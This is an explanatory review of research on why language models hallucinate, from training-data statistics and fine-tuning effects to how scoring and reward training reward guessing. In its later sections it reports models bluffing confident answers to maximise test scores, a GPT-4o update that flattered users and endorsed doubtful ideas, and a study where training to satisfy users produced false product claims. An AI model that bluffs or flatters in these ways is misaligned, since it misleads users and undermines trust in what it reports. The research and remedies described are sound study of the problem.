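Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own.

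As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The error rate can be lower than the singleton rate because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. However, a bigram model can also combine parts of two true records into a false one, because it predicts each item from only the one before it. Some of the errors may therefore come from this limit rather than from missing facts.

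The pair then fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, subject, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less when the rate was lower.

They also tested the role of calibration by disturbing it. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. This reduced hallucination by about 40% in the smaller T5 model and left accuracy on direct questions roughly unchanged. The repeated examples made the model overconfident about some true facts, so it sampled less often from the uncertain ones.

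Repetition was less effective in GPT-2, where early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10% and late repetition increased it. This matters because GPT-2 has the same basic design as the models behind today's chatbots. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

Duplicating every training example does not reduce hallucination. When Miao and Kearns did this with a bigram model, its hallucination rate returned to its original level. Copying every document would reduce the singleton rate to zero, but the copies would add no information. The theorem would also no longer apply, because it requires independent examples.

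The experiments support the direction of the effect but do not test the exact bound. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data, and they treated the formula as a guide. They used small fine-tuning runs in place of pretraining. The paper's reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, are presumably Kalai and Vempala, so its publication is not an independent endorsement of their theory. Testing a commercial model would require its singleton rate, which outsiders can seldom calculate.

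### Patterns a model cannot represent

Some errors come from the model's design rather than from missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues give the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, however much text it is trained on.

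For questions with C options, exactly one of which is right, the researchers prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve. For the trigram model C is 2 and opt is ½, so it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. This bound has no δ, and so it holds whether or not the model is calibrated.

Modern models have a similar weakness with spelling. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. These models receive a word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Assuming the two DeepSeek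 models had similar training data, both had the information available, and R1 was better at using it.

### Problems that are too hard to compute

A model may also lack the computing power to find an answer. A securely encrypted message determines its contents, but no feasible computation can recover them without the key. The classifier then can't tell the true contents from a plausible alternative, and the theorem implies that a calibrated model will often make something up, even though "I don't know" would be a valid response.

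*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists other problems of this kind. One is to write out every string of a given length using two characters. There are 1,024 such strings of length 10 but more than a million of length 20, and each extra character of length doubles the number. Larger models still fail at this task, but at greater lengths. A model that can run a program has a better chance on moderately long lists, but the program cannot finish very long ones.

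### Errors copied from the training data

Real training text contains errors, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them along with the true statements. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely in the training text. They contrasted these with ordinary failures to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 instead of 152,643 when asked for 1,241 × 123. Better learning should correct the multiplication but could make a model more likely to repeat a popular myth.

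TruthfulQA has 817 questions, across 38 categories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. Examples include whether coughing can stop a heart attack and what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. GPT-3, the best model tested, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These scores count "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

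Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family scored 17% lower than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave an unhelpful but true reply about mirrors and glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues' choice of questions may have exaggerated this trend. They wrote 437 of them by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding any it consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. But the same decline appeared in other model families. Larger models did better on ordinary questions with the same wording pattern, so the misconceptions probably caused their errors, rather than the phrasing.

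The trend did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributes this partly to post-training aimed at truthfulness. On some other tasks, performance also gets worse as models grow and then improves beyond a certain size, a pattern that Communications of the ACM describes as "U-shaped scaling". The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to current assistants, but it shows that pretraining on more text does not by itself correct the falsehoods in that text.

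Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data in their theorem. They expect real pretrained models to err more often than its bounds require, because those models also copy errors from their training data.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training. They define the truth as a function that gives one correct output for every possible input, and they count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century. It lists all the models and all the questions, and then chooses the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the construction looks like this:

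| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the bold answer above it, so model 1 fails on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The same method works for an endless list of models. If each correct answer instead differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, every model fails on infinitely many questions.

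The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on real assistants. The proof defines the correct answers so that every model gets some wrong, whereas Kalai's birthday does not depend on what any model answers. It shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, which does not mean that every model must make mistakes in this one. Xu and colleagues apply this result to real models by treating their formal world as part of the real one, which is the weakest step in their argument. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a database.

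Failing on infinitely many questions also may not matter in practice. There are infinitely many possible prompts longer than a billion characters, and nobody is likely to type any of them. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept a slightly stronger version of the impossibility theorem. But they prove that good enough training data and algorithms can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given some knowledge of how long users' prompts tend to be.

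The result by Suzuki and colleagues is a good reply to the inevitability argument but not a practical training method. They make no assumptions about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so in the worst case the training data would have to cover nearly every prompt users are likely to enter.

One reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They argue that a model that answers any unseen question will be wrong in some formal world, but the calculator will still add 3 and 8 correctly in the real world.

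Hallucination is therefore avoidable, but the database system that avoids it would be useless for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on the same trade-off by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

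Kalai and colleagues' theorem is narrower than Xu and colleagues' but more informative about real models. It applies to pretrained models, which have a small δ because of how developers train them. Post-training can change this by teaching a model to abstain where the training text would have supplied a date. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on the example answers it learns from and on whether developers' scoring gives any credit for "I don't know".

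## Mismatched generalisation: answering beyond what the model knows

An assistant could respond to gaps in its pretrained knowledge by saying "I don't know", but it often invents an answer instead. One explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which a trained behaviour, such as answering fluently and specifically, extends to more questions than the knowledge or truthfulness training that should accompany it.

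*Jailbroken* (2023), a safety research paper, used the term "mismatched generalisation" for capabilities that a model acquires from varied pretraining text but that its narrower safety training does not cover. Applying the term to false statements extends that idea in a way researchers can test. If the habit of answering spreads from one question to others, training a model on answers it had no way of knowing should lead it to invent more answers elsewhere, and training it to abstain on such questions should lead it to abstain elsewhere too.

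### Learning to answer without knowing

Fine-tuning, the first part of post-training, trains a model on example answers. The people who write these examples know facts the model has not learned. If one of them supplies Kalai's correct birthday, a model with no record of Kalai can memorise the date, but it can also learn to answer birthday questions with a date whether or not it has the correct one.

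Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of such examples on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model with no post-training. They used questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model already knew, they gave it each question ten times, after a different set of sample questions and answers each time. Each time, they recorded the answer it produced by always taking the likeliest token, plus 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. One was the location of Benedict, a place in Hubbard County that the model variously put in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

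The team then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on new questions. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when a copy had learned few of them, they did little harm. By the end it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. When half the dataset was unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% at the end. A simple formula described the results:

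accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the whole dataset made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

The model began to make errors even on facts it had previously always given correctly. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known questions correctly when training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% when training ran to the end. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that were not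 based on what it knew.

They also replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Part of that improvement comes from skipping hard questions. More importantly, further training no longer reduced accuracy, which was still 61.8% at the end.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit more directly. They reasoned that a model struggling to learn the answer to an unfamiliar question can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the answers to familiar questions were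 spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C.

In tests on new questions, both models favoured the correct letter when the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter. The second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even on questions whose correct answer was A or D.

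The same team then used trivia questions to compare two ways of teaching a model to abstain. One dataset gave "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, and the other gave it equally often but to questions picked at random. Only the model trained on the first dataset abstained more as questions became less familiar, so it matters which questions are given that answer, not just how many. The experiments used one small model and short answers, but they are good evidence that fine-tuning teaches a default response to unfamiliar questions.

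### False confidence before fine-tuning

A model can become overconfident without any example answers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city. Because the people were invented, the researchers could calculate exactly how well a model would do using only how common each university or city was.

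The model quickly reached that level and stayed there for a long time. During this plateau, it developed the internal mechanisms for looking up a person by name. It started to learn facts about individuals only afterwards.

The researchers also tested the model on people who were not in its training data. The best response would have been to give each university a probability that matched how common it was, and during the plateau the model did roughly that. But as soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had not seen. It was less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its confidence still gave some indication of what it did not know.

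This result supports the extended idea of mismatched generalisation, because the skill of looking up a name is useful for people in the training data but harmful when applied to anyone else. It also means that fine-tuning is not the only cause of the problem. A developer who removed every unknown fact from the example answers would still be fine-tuning a model that was already too confident about people missing from its training data.

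### Habit or interference?

Zucchet and colleagues found a second problem when they fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred training steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies back in only partly prevented this. The mechanism for looking up facts remained stable, so the researchers suspected that the new facts were overwriting the old ones.

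That suggests that the model Gekhman and colleagues studied may have been losing facts rather than learning a habit of unsupported answering. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations, mainly using Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They first reproduced the original effect. Accuracy on well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown ones, but it did not fall when they trained the model on known facts alone.

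They then made up places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than 4 points with the identifiers. A general habit of answering without knowledge does not explain this difference, because the model had no prior knowledge of either kind of place. A simple lack of storage space does not explain it either, because the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

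The team also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the invented names with pieces of identifiers. With 10,000 facts for each of the four kinds, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The loss was larger when the model's internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a list of numbers representing each name to an answer. Teaching it a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old name by

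change = η × a × ρ

where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), a is how strongly the new example pushes that answer up or down, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names overlap. One such change is small, but thousands can accumulate until "Greece" overtakes "Italy". An identifier pushes just as hard towards Greece but overlaps little with Milan. The formula is a simplification that predicts which new names will do more damage, not how much.

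A remedy called self-distillation follows from this explanation. The developer saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and then penalises later versions whose output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to about 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. On Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and responses, it reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

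Interference is probably the main reason these models lost facts they had known. But the habit explanation is still needed, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning. Their definition excludes an invented birthday for someone the model has never encountered. Kang and colleagues tested such questions, and interference between names does not explain why a model would choose B or C. The "I don't know" experiment by Gekhman and colleagues fits both explanations, since the new labels removed the new facts along with the unsupported answers.

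Developers can also reduce hallucination through their choice of training examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes adding a small number of facts the model already knows to the later stages of training, which made the model hallucinate less. This is easier than checking every example in a large dataset against the model's knowledge.

### When an association overrides the question

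Models also give wrong answers when they have the necessary facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a strong association from the training text can override a condition in the question. The model then applies the association where it does not hold. These cases fit the idea of mismatched generalisation more loosely, because the model does not lack knowledge.

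To test this, the researchers paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. One question describes someone who could be either Albert Einstein or the physicist Edward Witten, but who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. The models saw only the two names and the description, and could not look anything up.

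In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model about the deciding fact for each scientist, for example whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's errors where it had answered both questions correctly.

| Model and setting | Error rate | Errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 23.90% | 60.66% |
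| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 6.22% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.23% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.56% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, less reasoning | 2.50% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, more reasoning | 3.15% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, less reasoning | 11.76% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 10.26% | 53.00% |

Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because it helped to write the questions. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model had an error rate above 3.38%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. The models could therefore compare two profiles they were given, but without the profiles they often failed to recall and apply the deciding fact.

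The last column probably overstates what the models knew, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing. With less reasoning, Claude made 424 errors after answering both separate questions correctly. On another 667 questions, it had only one of the two facts right. If its guesses are right half the time, a similar number of the cases with both facts right may include a lucky guess. Claude's error rate on those 667 questions was about 40%. At that rate, about 270 of the 424 errors could come from cases where it had guessed one of the facts, leaving more than 150 that lack of knowledge does not explain.

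Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which the obvious answer conflicts with a practical requirement. In their motivating example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there. In another question, a payroll office scans receipts and a toll agency gives refunds only for original receipts. Asked what to submit to payroll, a model chose the original, which the person needs for the refund. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Because the researchers designed the questions as traps, these rates do not measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

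### The theorem behind the tests

Hu and colleagues describe answering as a choice between paths. Each path consists of a cue in the prompt and the task that the model associates with it. In the car-wash question, the misleading path runs from "50 metres" to choosing a way to travel a short distance. The correct path runs from "car wash" to getting the car there. Their theorem compares the probabilities of the two answers:

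P(walk) / P(drive) ≳ (πₛ / π꜀) × (qₛ / q꜀)

The symbol ≳ means "is at least roughly". πₛ and π꜀ are the frequencies of the misleading and correct paths in the pretraining text, and qₛ and q꜀ are the probabilities that each path leads to its own answer. If the misleading path is ten times as common and both paths are equally likely to lead to their answers, the model is at least about ten times as likely to recommend walking.

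The proof needs these assumptions:

- Cues and tasks outside the two paths have almost no influence.
- Once the prompt has brought up the two cues and tasks, the rest of its wording does not change their relative weight.
- Each path almost never leads to the other path's answer, and the misleading path leads to its own answer at least as reliably as the correct path does.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which rules out the model using the rest of the prompt to decide which cue matters. A model that could do this might avoid the error. Hu and colleagues consider the assumption suitable for cues that rarely appear together in training text. They also give a looser version, in which the prompt can shift the balance by a limited amount but the model still follows a path that is common enough.

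Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With less reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17.40% in those cases and 34.19% in the rest. This contradicts a simple version of the frequency explanation, in which models merely favour famous names. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant associations must be more specific, for example between a scientist and a particular award or university. The experiments show that models fail to use facts they have, but they do not show that frequency is the cause, because outsiders cannot measure how often such associations occur in the training data of commercial models.

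### What happens inside a model

A model that could detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer could avoid some of these errors. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this ability in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

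Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan" but not "Michael Jordan", and to the film title "20 Angry Men" but not "12 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name.

The researchers then changed the features' strength while the model was answering. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions, and it even declined to answer about a famous basketball player. The unaltered model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. The "unknown" feature also reduced how much later parts of the model attended to the name, which made it harder for them to retrieve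 facts.

The team found these features in the base version of Gemma 2, before post-training, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently connected refusal to a signal that already existed. Developers can build on this signal, but it only reflects whether the model recognises a name, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact the user is asking for.

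Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the model, traced how its features affected one another, and checked the results by suppressing features in the original. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that the model declined unfamiliar questions by default and that features for known names could override this. Claude declined to answer a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but began to hallucinate when the researchers added a signal of familiarity.

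The override can also activate wrongly without any interference. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of a user asking for the title of a less famous paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name is familiar, so the "known" features become active and suppress the default refusal. But the model may have learned who Karpathy is without learning what the paper is called, in which case the most likely continuation is a plausible title in the right field. Asking about a less famous author might have been safer, because the refusal would have remained in place.

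This explanation is based on a limited number of examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are among the successes. Ferrando and colleagues' results also held for Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects were weaker in that model and in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller Gemma model.

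Recognising a name would not prevent the errors about similar scientists either, since the model may know both of them well. Hu and colleagues tested three tools designed to detect errors from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the tools scored between 0.57 and 0.66 on the scientist questions. A checker given both scientists' profiles scored up to 0.99.

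### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and unrecognised ignorance

A model lacks some facts, as the singleton bound suggests, and can get them only from new information. Fine-tuning is an unreliable way to add them. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a specialist subject reached 80% accuracy on questions resembling its training data, but recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names. A model given a document that contains the fact does not need to have stored it.

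In other cases the model has the fact but does not use it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined 13 models and found this to be the larger problem in the strongest ones. Leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Extra reasoning is therefore a sensible remedy for unused knowledge, although it made little difference to GPT-5.2 on the scientist questions and did not help Gemini.

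Fine-tuning can help here too, if it uses the right examples. Gekhman and colleagues got their best results by training on facts that the model had got right only some of the time. Accuracy on other facts of this kind was then 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on the best-known facts.

A single wrong answer is not enough to tell whether the model lacks a fact or has trouble retrieving it. Rewording the question does not settle this either, because the persistent errors that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls confabulation may come from memory that is "absent or inaccessible". A better test is to ask separately for the fact the answer depends on, as Hu and colleagues did, especially if the question requires a name or date rather than yes or no.

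To learn to recognise when it doesn't know something, a model needs training examples in which "I don't know" is the answer to questions it cannot answer, and those questions differ from model to model. New facts or better recall will not teach it this. A developer could use such examples to stop a model from inventing Kalai's birthday without telling it the date. They would not help the person at the car wash, whose question already contains everything the model needs. A model that has learned to abstain may also start guessing again later in post-training if the rewards favour guesses.

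## How scoring and reward training encourage guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" scores no better than an error. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore gives the best expected score however small p is, even for an unknown birthday, where p is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in written exams. Students learn after leaving school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers still judge models mainly by their scores on tests.

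Developers often use the same kind of score as a reward in post-training, with a program marking the model's answers to practice questions. If errors and abstentions both score zero, the model never gets a higher reward for abstaining than for guessing.

### The threshold rule

A test can discourage guessing by deducting L points for each error. The average score for answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

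Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

A model that is 60% sure of an answer averages 0.6 points by guessing when a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

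| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test designer can set a confidence threshold t by making the penalty for an error L = t / (1 − t). A 75% threshold therefore needs a penalty of 3, though the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints it as 2. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention c and an error 0, the model should answer only when p, its probability of being right, is greater than c.

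### Tests that state their scoring

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its grading instructions than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

This scoring can rank the less reliable model first. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but deducting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a deduction of 1 point, both models would score below zero, because both gave more wrong answers than right ones.

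Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering. Some exams, including India's JEE, the entrance exam for engineering colleges, already tell candidates how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. If the penalty is secret, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best, but a model told the penalty can adjust how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, since a few separate hallucination tests will not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

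In their 2026 *Nature* paper, they tried it on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple check, which Horokh and Rizzo describe in their notes on a lecture by Kalai (*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, 2026). The software asks the model the question twice, then asks the same model whether the two answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

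The check reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved scores at every penalty. The models also abstained more often when told the scoring, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. Telling a model the threshold is of limited use if it misjudges how likely it is to be right.

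### Calibration after reward training

Reward training can make a model worse at judging how likely its answers are to be right. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after post-training.

Some reasoning models from 2025, which developers trained with rewards to work through a problem before answering, also made more errors than their predecessors. On OpenAI's test of facts about people, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. These figures do not show whether reward training caused the increase, because the models also differed in other ways.

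Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of reward training by comparing the same models before and after it. They used o3-mini to make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the solver must identify it from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many solutions. After ordinary reward training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

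All four small open models in the study abstained less after training that rewarded only correct answers, even though every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model now abstained on 85% of the word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on ordinary school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model's abstention rate rose only from 0% to 4%.

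Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, after training that covered only mathematics. Shi and colleagues take such results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That conclusion is too strong because the study included no answerable factual questions. A model that had begun to refuse most questions outside mathematics would have done equally well.

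### Sycophancy

When the reward comes from people's ratings, a model can also learn to please the raters. Someone who believes a myth may give a higher rating to an answer that confirms it. If enough raters do this, training makes the model more likely to agree with such myths, even on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Penalizing errors does not help here unless whoever marks the errors knows the truth better than the rater does.

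On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it more flattering and more willing to endorse users' doubtful ideas. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

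Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. There is clearer evidence of the mechanism in the shopping-assistant experiment by Liang and colleagues, where training to satisfy users led to more false claims about products.

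### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for getting that right too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36, the highest average possible. In general, stating the true probability p earns p² on average. This is larger for likelier answers, so the model still has a reason to give its best one. With the second term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

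The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
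| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Right-or-wrong rewards thus made calibration worse only on kinds of question that the training did not cover. On the kind it did cover, calibration error fell, probably because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, since the model's confidence carried over to new tasks but its improved accuracy did not.

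Adding confidence to the reward lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the calibration error on new tasks was still large, at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. By the threshold rule, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The training method compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same question. If the model abstains once and errs once, a right-or-wrong reward gives both attempts the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward favours the abstention. If the second attempt is correct instead, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely.

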